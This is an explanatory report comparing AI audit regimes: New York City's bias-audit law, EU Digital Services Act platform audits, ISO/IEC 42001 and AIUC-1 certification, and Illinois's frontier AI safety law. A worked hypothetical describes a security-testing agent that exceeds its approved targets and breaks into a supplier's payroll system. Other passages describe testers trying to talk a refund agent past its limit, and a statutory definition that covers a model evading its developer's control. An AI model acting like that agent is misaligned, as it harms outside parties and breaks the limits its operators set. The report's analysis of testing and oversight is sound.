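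The published results were also remarkably good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in 13 reports were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues could not say why, but employers may be publishing favorable audits and withholding the rest. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, forthcoming work cited in the study suggests that many hiring tools do not meet the four-fifths threshold. An employer with a poor result would have good reason to withhold it, because publishing it could attract a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines.

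More audits appeared later, and in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analyzed 116 that were public between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found them hard to locate and interpret. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law and concluded in *Auditing Work* that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear.

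### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city agency looked at 32 companies that published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and much of what it missed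 had little to do with arithmetic, so the gap does not mean that the impact ratio is hard to calculate.

The agency relied mainly on complaints. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the agency, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Many applicants would not have known they had reason to complain, since they cannot see how much weight an employer gives to a score.

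The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The agency accepted ten in full and one in part, and promised better reviews of published audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

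Sam Levine, a former consumer protection director at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the agency's commissioner. In April 2026, after his appointment, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that Local Law 144 remained in effect in August 2026. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, but a study alone does not change what auditors must calculate.

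### The criterion audit

Some auditors have tried to do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", modeled on financial auditing, in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets a public list of requirements drawn from a law or standard. Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, which sells these audits, so they have a commercial interest in the method as well as experience using it.

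The auditor first learns how the system works and what the law requires of it. The company then submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor checks whether that evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. The published report states whether the system met each criterion, the overall result and the auditor's opinion.

For Local Law 144, Lam and colleagues wrote 14 main criteria in three groups. Eight concern the impact ratios and the decisions behind them. The company must define the tool, describe the data, and justify what it counts as a positive outcome. If a recruiter interviews 300 candidates and hires 20, an auditor could get very different ratios depending on whether interviews or hires count as the positive outcome. Where the audit uses selection rates, the criteria also call for tests of statistical significance, which would help a reader judge the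 Native American men's rate in the table, since it depends on only six people.

Three more criteria cover governance. A person or team at the company must be accountable for the risk of bias, have defined duties, and show evidence of having carried them out. A sub-criterion requires that they have influence over changes to the product.

The last three require a risk assessment, which can reveal problems that the ratio misses. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a tool lists candidates over several pages, and recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. An auditor who knew this could ask whether the company's measure accounts for the order of the list.

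These additions make the audit more informative but also give auditors more to disagree about. Auditors can easily agree on whether a company has completed a risk assessment, but they may disagree on whether it shows "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", as one criterion requires. The law doesn't require the governance and risk criteria, so a company that dislikes them can hire an auditor who only does the calculation. Lam and colleagues warn of this practice, known as opinion shopping, and note that an employer can comply with the law even if its tool fails the audit.

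### Is a narrow duty better?

Local Law 144 comes close to passing the two-auditor test. Two auditors will get the same impact ratios if they use the same data, define "selected" the same way and treat small groups the same way.

But the ratios cover only one harm, unequal selection by sex, race and ethnicity. Software that chose candidates at random would usually score close to 1.00 for every large group, even though it would be useless for finding good employees. A bias audit under Local Law 144 also does not cover age or disability, so it would not have measured the harm in a case that Wright and colleagues mention, in which software had automatically screened out all older applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, settled that case in 2023.

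A more serious problem is that employers can control whether the law applies to them. Suppose two companies buy the same résumé-scoring tool. One weights the score at 50%, an interview at 30% and references at 20% in its decisions. It needs an audit because the score outweighs every other criterion. The other weights the score and the interview at 40% each and never lets the score overrule other factors, so it does not need an audit. Applicants cannot see the difference, and nobody outside the second company routinely checks that it follows its stated weights.

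Supporters of narrow duties can reply that broad ones would have been worse. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, made a version of this argument for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Tomkowitz opposed new city bills that defined terms such as "AI model" broadly, and asked for duties limited to clearly defined high-risk uses, with objective public standards in place before enforcement begins. Lam and colleagues also favor a precise and narrow scope because it lets people measure and compare how well audits perform, but they caution that an overly restrictive law can turn the audit into a checklist exercise.

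New York's record mostly supports the narrow approach to measurement. The Comptroller's staff could identify 17 potential violations because the rules specified what an audit must contain and what an employer must post. If the law had only required employers to use fair tools, the staff would first have had to define "fair".

There is much less support for letting employers decide whether they are covered. The city could fix that without broadening the audit, by covering every tool that ranks or filters applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. An auditor could check from the software's settings and logs whether a tool ranks people, which is much easier than establishing how much a hiring manager relied on a score.

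## The EU's audits of systemic risk at large online platforms

Unlike New York's rules, which cover one harm and prescribe the calculations, the European Union's rules for the largest online platforms list broad harms to society and leave platforms and their auditors to decide how to assess them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, about 10% of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates and supervises these services. They include Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, Booking.com and Wikipedia.

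### From societal risk to yearly audit

Article 34 of the Act requires each designated service to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from its design, its algorithms or the way people use it. The Act names four groups of systemic risk without defining the term: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being. These risks can come from misuse, such as a network of fake accounts spreading lies before an election, or from something closer to model failure, such as an algorithm that keeps showing extreme dieting videos to a teenager.

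The service must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

Article 37 requires the company to hire and pay an independent auditor each year to check whether it complied with these duties and the Act's others. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same service for more than ten years in a row. If the findings are not positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company must either make them or explain publicly why it will not.

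### The audit rules

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors conduct these audits. They must reach reasonable assurance and give one of three conclusions on each duty. "Positive" means that the company complied, "positive with comments" that it complied but the auditor suggests improvements, and "negative" that it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, however minor the duty.

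Before testing anything, the auditor estimates the "audit risk", which is the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion. It has three parts:

- Inherent risk is the chance of non-compliance that comes with the service or the duty itself. It would be high for the duty to protect minors at a video app popular with children.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch an error in what it tells the auditor.
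- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses the error too.

The regulation gives no formula, but financial auditors often multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. If an auditor puts a platform's inherent risk at 80% and its control risk at 50%, and will accept a 4% chance of a wrong conclusion, detection risk can be no higher than 10%, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the platform's controls were completely ineffective, control risk would be 100%, and the auditor would have to test enough to bring detection risk down to 5%.

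The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, in numbers or in words. If a platform must confirm that it has received each complaint, for example, the threshold might be 5% of confirmations missing. A 5% shortfall in diligence is much harder to define. Both the risk estimates and the threshold depend on the auditor being able to recognize non-compliance.

### Who writes the benchmarks

Because Articles 34 and 35 were new, the Commission gave auditors specific questions about them. Auditors must examine how the company identified its risks, how it assessed their probability and severity, what sources it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected. For Article 35, they must also compare how the company dealt with each risk before and after it introduced a safeguard.

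These questions have no defined passing standard. Auditors must decide whether the company "appropriately" identified its risks, which is no easier to measure than whether it did so "diligently". In its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), KPMG, which performs these audits itself, attributes the many comments under the two articles to broad and subjective interpretation and calls for more guidance.

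Under the Commission's audit rules, platforms and auditors should develop the benchmarks. A platform must give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. If the platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has doubts about it, the auditor should give a "positive with comments" opinion rather than a "negative" one. The auditor's comments can draw on Commission guidelines, court rulings and other outside sources, so the benchmarks might improve from year to year.

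The audits have at least made some of these benchmarks public. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that Facebook interprets its duty to handle users' complaints in a timely way to mean within 72 hours. The Act also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook blocks users for 24 hours after seven infringements in a year. If a rival set its threshold at twenty, an auditor who accepted each company's definition could give both a positive conclusion.

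Holznagel objects that auditors who work this way are checking compliance with the company's reading of the law, when Article 37 requires them to check compliance with the law itself. He thinks auditors should interpret the Act themselves, even if they disagree with one another as lower courts do, because competing readings would help everyone settle on a standard. Those disagreements could be useful to a regulator, but for a reader who wants to rely on a particular opinion, the result may depend on which auditor the platform hired.

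### Article 34 in YouTube's first audit

The accounting firm EY audited YouTube for the period from August 28, 2023 to May 31, 2024. YouTube's management, not EY, was responsible for interpreting the law and developing benchmarks. EY's audit of Facebook was similar. Holznagel found that EY had copied the text of the Act into its report as the audit criteria, adding management's definition of a term where one existed. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation.

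EY checked YouTube's risk assessment by inspecting the scoring criteria, the thresholds, and the reasons for the probability and severity that YouTube had assigned to each risk. It read the documentation and code of the recommender system, which chooses the videos to show, and confirmed that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. EY concluded from YouTube's written reasoning that the company had "appropriately identified and assessed" how deliberate manipulation of the service affects its risks.

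Suppose YouTube had rated the risk of its recommendations leading teenagers to self-harm videos as severe but unlikely. Checks like these could establish that the rating followed the company's scale and that someone had written down a reason for it. To find out whether "unlikely" was correct, an auditor might have to set up accounts posing as teenagers and count how many self-harm videos the recommender system showed them. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned YouTube's scores or made its own estimates, but the wording suggested to him that it had done neither.

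EY's conclusions on Article 34 were favorable. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) compared all 19 first-round reports and found that only X, formerly Twitter, received negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. Four other platforms, not including YouTube, received no conclusion on the main duties.

EY also stated that it gave no "opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems. It explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. This is a large exclusion, because Article 34 requires platforms to assess risks from their algorithmic systems.

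The audit rules may have allowed auditors to skip testing. Auditors must analyze algorithmic systems, but they have to test them only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider a test necessary. Holznagel argues that academic research, journalism and whistleblowers had already given auditors ample reason for doubt.

Readers of EY's report can therefore be fairly confident that YouTube had a process for scoring its risks and followed it. That finding is about compliance with a stated procedure, while the public concern behind Article 34 is the level of risk.

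### Two auditors, one article

Facebook and X were both under investigation by the Commission when their first audits took place, and their auditors handled Article 34 very differently.

In its Facebook audit, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the main duties in Articles 34 and 35. It reasoned that its evidence was insufficient because the investigation might produce significant contrary evidence. EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully and placed no limits on its work. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, had recommended withholding conclusions in many such cases. Auditors withheld conclusions in the same way for Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress.

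FTI Consulting (2024), which audited X, reached conclusions despite the investigation. According to Albert, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data-related risks separately, but did not produce the assessment. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but limits how far they spread. FTI criticized X for treating this policy only as a safeguard and not considering whether it also created risk.

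Most of these findings concern work that X had not done or could not show it had done. An auditor can establish that without estimating how much harm X causes, and a second auditor would probably agree. The criticism of the speech policy takes more judgment. Holznagel points out that X may also have complied less than other platforms, so differences in the auditors' strictness may not fully explain the different results.

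EY's caution makes more sense for a positive conclusion than for a negative one. Evidence held by the Commission could easily show that a seemingly sound risk assessment was wrong, but it is unlikely to make up for an assessment the company never wrote. The audit rules let auditors explain why they could not reach reasonable assurance, but Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 allows them to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. When auditors skip duties for this reason, the public gets no independent view on the duties that worry the regulator most.

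X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, whose report (X, 2025) covers August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025. BDO followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating.

X could have expected BDO to withhold its opinion on these duties, so changing auditors had much the same effect as opinion shopping. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU rules require it periodically. Of the other platforms among the original 19, only AliExpress changed auditors after the first round.

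### Three rounds of reports

The platforms published the first round of audits in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19. According to KPMG's study, 16 of the 19 audits (84%) ended in a negative overall opinion. In the second round, a year later, 19 of 23 audits did. Of the other four, the pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Between the two rounds, the share of positive conclusions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%.

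These totals are a poor basis for comparing the platforms. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any single duty. EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion for the same reason. BDO's opinion seems to conflict with the Commission's rules, which require at least one negative conclusion for a negative overall opinion.

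Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of them in the second. Part of this increase may come from how conclusions were counted, since Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion per article of the Digital Services Act and KPMG applied it to every duty within that article.

The figures for particular duties are more useful. The table shows KPMG's results for the second round. Its last row covers a much narrower duty, to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it.

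| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how algorithms, moderation and other factors affect them, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
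| Notify people who report illegal content, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors reached negative conclusions on notification far more often than on systemic risk. An auditor can take a sample of reports and count how many people received a complete and timely answer, but has no similar count for the duty to reduce risks to elections. The difference therefore doesn't show that platforms are better at reducing systemic risk than at notifying people. The comments on the systemic risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 mostly concerned documentation, such as how companies record their assessments of new products.

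Albert found the auditors' recommendations generally vague and procedural, and reported that several researchers had struggled to work out what methods and evidence the auditors used. KPMG also found that auditors did not consistently disclose how they had tested each duty. ECNL, a civil society group, concluded in its review *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) that the platforms' own risk assessments, in their current form, are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

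*Evaluating Systemic Risk Management Under the DSA*, from the regulation think tank CERRE, repeats an earlier call for benchmarks that establish what good mitigation looks like in each area of risk. The most favorable assessment comes from Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*, which judged the first audits more useful on average than the risk assessments, partly because auditors went through the Act article by article.

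Platforms began publishing the third round of reports in late 2026, and some were still missing on December 1. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes one clear disagreement between an auditor and its client. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push users toward less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

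Auditors now have an outside benchmark for child protection. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines under which platforms cannot rely on users to state their own age and must verify age for high-risk content. The guidelines are not binding, but most companies now compare their child protection measures with them. An auditor can use them to check whether a site verifies ages, instead of relying on the site's own view of what is appropriate.

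### Generative AI and ChatGPT

The audit rules, written in 2023, already mention chat functions built on large language models. To determine whether a platform has reduced the risks of such a function, an auditor should first assess the company's controls and then choose tests according to how robust those controls are. If the controls are weak, the auditor should combine several methods, including tests in simulated environments.

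Scott and Jahangir report that most companies rated generative AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 risk assessments, but that by 2026 they considered it when assessing every kind of harm. Google added the risks of people using AI when they are thinking about suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported that it had labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. An auditor could check that count, but TikTok did not make clear whether it covered all the synthetic videos on the platform, so it does not show how many the company missed.

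The most serious case so far involves Grok, the chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, people could use it to undress or sexualize people in real photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images it generated at 23,000 or more. The Commission is investigating. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but treated the problem mostly as one of images made elsewhere.

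An auditor could easily check whether X assessed the risks of Grok's image-editing feature before launching it, because a dated document would show this. But the duty applies only to features likely to have a critical impact, and auditors have avoided defining "critical impact". In the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out such an assessment, but did not name any feature that should have had one. If X's auditor again withholds conclusions on duties under investigation, its report may not address Grok's image editing.

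ChatGPT came under these rules on August 31, 2026, when the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and that ChatGPT has met this definition since it gained access to the web. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

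OpenAI must comply with the Act and complete its first risk assessment by January 2027. The first audit period begins then, and the auditor has up to a year to complete the report. The first audit of ChatGPT under the Act may therefore not be ready until about January 2028, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the models it offers today.

The auditor will also need to know how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe them as applying to the search function, and expect the Commission to resolve many of the remaining questions through its supervision. If a voter asks ChatGPT when the polls close, it may search the web or answer from what the model learned in training. A wrong time could cause the voter to miss the election either way, and OpenAI's logs would show whether ChatGPT had searched. But if the duties stop at search, the auditor would have no reason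 under the Act to examine answers given without one, including any help the model might give someone planning a crime.

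## ISO/IEC 42001 and other standards for certifying AI management

The EU's platform audits are compulsory, but companies can also volunteer for an audit of how they manage AI. The main international standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged. Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2026), has published it as a European standard, though that alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act.

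A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organization uses to run some part of its work. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that a company runs such a system for AI and that the system meets the standard's requirements. It does not attest that any AI model is safe. A certificate is accredited if a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, has checked the firm that issued it.

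### What the company decides

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organization that provides or uses AI, from a clinic with one diagnostic tool to a developer of the most capable models, so it leaves most of the substance of AI management for each organization to decide.

The company first sets the scope, meaning the parts of its work that the management system covers. It could include its customer-service chatbot and leave out its coding agent, as long as it documents this.

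The organization then writes its own risk criteria, because the standard requires criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks but supplies none. The standard defines risk only as the "effect of uncertainty", and a note leaves each organization to adopt a view of risk that suits its context.

The company then assesses each risk. It considers the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates the likelihood where applicable, and compares the results with its criteria. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". This requirement resembles the two-auditor test but applies only within one company, so two companies could rate the same agent differently and both conform.

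A separate impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The standard does not list types of misuse, so a company has to work out for itself whether, for example, fraudsters might use its voice-cloning tool.

Finally, the company chooses its controls. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls for areas such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. The company compares its choices with this list, and may leave controls out or add others. It explains each inclusion and exclusion in a document called the statement of applicability. Managers must approve the risk treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

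### How certifiers check it

The certifier audits the company in two stages. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, stage 1 typically takes one or two days and covers the company's readiness and the design of its management system, including its policies and documents. In stage 2, the auditor checks whether the company has put the system into practice.

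An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Surveillance audits take about a third as long as the initial audit and can last from two days to five or more, which implies roughly six to fifteen days for the initial audit. In that time, auditors can interview staff and sample records but can do little testing of how a model behaves.

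ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers to ISO's general rules for certifying management systems. Certifiers may not advise their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. Each auditor must have worked full-time in information technology or data protection for at least four years and have at least one year of experience with AI systems.

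Before the audit, the certifier must ask the client whether it will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier cannot audit the system adequately without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. The accounting standards have a similar rule for clients who restrict an auditor's work.

The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorize the company to label products, processes or services. A company may therefore advertise that its management system is certified, but it may not use the certificate to label its agent as certified. ISO allows a separate product certification scheme to use the certificate to avoid duplicate tests.

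### Guidance from ISO and NIST

ISO/IEC 42001 refers companies to another standard, ISO/IEC 23894, for help deciding how much risk to accept and how to manage it. ISO/IEC 23894 contains guidance but no requirements, so an auditor could not find a company in breach of it. Under ISO/IEC 42006, audit teams should still know it, because it helps them judge whether a company's risk process makes sense.

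The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate.

NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI is more specific about what can go wrong. It names twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and "confabulation", in which a model confidently produces false information. It suggests actions for each risk, but NIST did not write them as audit criteria. An auditor could use the profile to check whether a developer had considered all twelve risks, but would need a test and a threshold from another source to report that a model gives too much help with a chemical weapon.

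### AIUC-1 and tests of behaviour

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The July 2026 version, which AIUC attached to the *Response to Consultation* it submitted to the Financial Stability Board, has 51 requirements in force. Many, such as keeping logs and assigning responsibility for changes, resemble ISO's controls. Others require outside experts to test the agent itself at least every three months.

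The table compares one of these requirements with the closest ISO control. A tool call is an agent's use of another program, for example to send an email or pay an invoice.

| | ISO/IEC 42001, control A.6.2.4 | AIUC-1, requirement D004 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Document how it will verify and validate its AI system, with criteria for using those measures | Have outside experts test whether the agent's tool calls go beyond what it may do, see or decide |
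| Who tests | Whoever the company chooses | Outside testers, currently AIUC |
| How often | The company decides | At least every three months |
| Who sets the pass mark | The company | The requirement gives none, and the company's own list of risks shapes the tests |
| Main evidence | The test plan, the criteria and records of their use | The testers' qualifications, methods and results, and any fixes |

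Suppose a shop's AI agent can issue refunds of up to $100. An auditor using the ISO control would check whether the shop had decided how to test refunds and had followed its plan. A tester using D004 would try to talk the agent into refunding $500 and record how often the attempts succeeded. The ISO audit supports a statement about whether the shop followed its procedure, while the test result supports one about how the agent behaves.

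ISO's guidance on the control suggests setting acceptable error rates and evaluating the system against them. But a company can leave the guidance out without justifying it. Even a company that follows the guidance can "manage the deficiencies" of a system that misses its target instead of keeping it off the market.

AIUC-1 also has weaknesses. AIUC writes the standard, runs the recurring tests and issues the certificate, although accredited outside firms, including the British standards company BSI, audit the controls. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

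The requirements are also less demanding for the most serious kinds of misuse. One requirement covers cyberattacks and another covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Under both, a company must "implement or document guardrails" to prevent the misuse, but neither includes a quarterly outside test. Another requirement provides for tests of high-risk outputs, but the company decides which outputs count as high-risk.

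### Combining several frameworks

Auditors who find no single standard sufficient may try to combine several. For the master's thesis *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* at Delft University of Technology, Sewandono (2023) interviewed AI auditors at one Dutch accountancy firm who were doing this. They collected questions from a range of frameworks for each new client, and had trouble fitting the questions together and deciding which were relevant. The clients mainly wanted assurance to help manage their reputations and stakeholder relations.

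For a thesis, Sewandono found fourteen auditing frameworks, including NIST's, and merged them into one general list of questions. Sewandono then adapted a method from sustainability reporting, in which stakeholders rank topics by importance, to choose among the questions. In a mock audit of Public Eye, Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system, this method produced a shorter list on privacy, transparency and fairness.

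The interviews cover only one firm. They also date from the year ISO published its standard, so auditors now have a more settled starting point. But the difficulty will probably remain when a client wants more than the standard covers. Two auditors who select different questions can reach different conclusions about the same system, even if neither makes a mistake. Asking stakeholders makes the selection less arbitrary, but they may miss some risks. For example, people who walk through a monitored square may not think to ask whether someone could hack the cameras.

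### A certified company's agent breaks in

Suppose a company sells an agent that tests the security of its customers' networks, and the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the agent. The company's criteria allow the agent to contact a machine outside the customer's approved list in at most one of every 500 test jobs. The agent does so once in 1,000 test jobs, and managers accept the remaining risk. After release, customers run 20,000 jobs a month. At the same rate, the agent would contact an unapproved machine in about 20 jobs a month. In the third month, it breaks into a supplier's payroll system.

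The break-in doesn't show that the certificate was wrong, because the company had set criteria, tested the agent against them and recorded its managers' decision. An auditor might have asked whether the company had thought enough about harm to outsiders, since the standard requires the risk assessment to consider individuals and societies. But the standard sets no limit that one stray contact in 500 would exceed.

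If the company never ran the tests and the stage 2 auditor missed this, the certificate was wrong. If the company ran them at first but stopped a month after the audit, the certificate was right when the certifier issued it, but the company no longer conformed. The next surveillance audit should catch this, possibly most of a year later. If the certificate covered only the company's customer-service chatbot, it did not cover the security agent, even if customers assumed it did.

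The standard defines a nonconformity as a failure to meet a requirement, including an obligatory or generally implied one. Staying out of other people's computers is surely such a requirement, so the company must also contain the problem, deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check whether anything similar has happened or could happen. If it apologized to the supplier but never searched its logs for the other 60 or so stray contacts, an auditor would have a clear failure to report. ISO requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the relevant part of the management system.

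Quarterly tests like those in AIUC-1 might not have prevented the break-in either. If outside testers ran 200 ordinary jobs and the agent strayed at the same rate, they would have about an 18% chance of seeing it stray at least once. They would need about 3,000 jobs for a 95% chance. Testers who deliberately tempted the agent to stray would probably do better, but their results would depend more on their skill.

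### Is process certification worth having?

The main advantage of certifying a process is that audits are repeatable, since two auditors would usually agree on whether a company keeps event logs, has written risk criteria and holds internal audits. The findings can also remain valid when the model changes. A test of version 4 may reveal little about version 5, but a company with a working process should test both. And a company that keeps no logs and investigates no failures is unlikely to notice when its agent misbehaves.

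Two companies can hold the same certificate but have different scopes, controls and limits on acceptable risk. A buyer may not be able to see those differences, because the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards requires a company to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

The more serious objection is that a company can hold a valid certificate and sell a dangerous product without cheating, because the company decides how much danger is acceptable. AIUC argues that a supplier's certificates can inform a bank's checks but do not show that a particular AI system is properly configured and controlled where the bank uses it. AIUC has an interest in this argument because it sells an alternative, but the security agent's break-in illustrates the same problem.

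Process certification is still useful if it leads buyers to read the documents behind it. A customer of the security company who asked for the scope, the statement of applicability and the risk criteria would have found the limit of one stray contact in 500 jobs. At 20,000 jobs a month, the company had decided in advance to accept up to 40 stray contacts a month.

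## Illinois's AI audit law and the state definitions of catastrophic risk

ISO certification is voluntary, but from January 2028 Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had laws on the safety of the most capable models, but Illinois went further by requiring developers to hire an independent party to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

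The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". A company is a frontier developer if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An auditor can check both figures. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the Act does not cover a company whose models reach the same abilities below that threshold.

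Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which the Act defines as the developer's protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The definition of "catastrophic risk" therefore determines much of what the auditor examines.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

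- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The Act excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models, from lawful federal activity, and from harm involving a model and other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so a developer's stock market losses after an accident would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

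| Words in the definition | Would two auditors agree? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "more than 50 people" | Usually, after an incident | Officials count deaths, but the Act does not define "serious injury" |
| More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Mostly | Insurers value buildings and equipment routinely, but stolen data is harder to price |
| "single incident" | Not always | One flaw could lead to ten break-ins in ten cities on the same day |
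| "foreseeable" | Often not | It depends on what a careful developer should have expected |
| "material" risk | Often not | The Act gives no minimum probability |
| "materially contribute" | Often not | It depends on what would have happened without the model |
| "expert-level assistance" | Only with an agreed test | Specialists could compare the model's help with an expert's, but the Act names no test |
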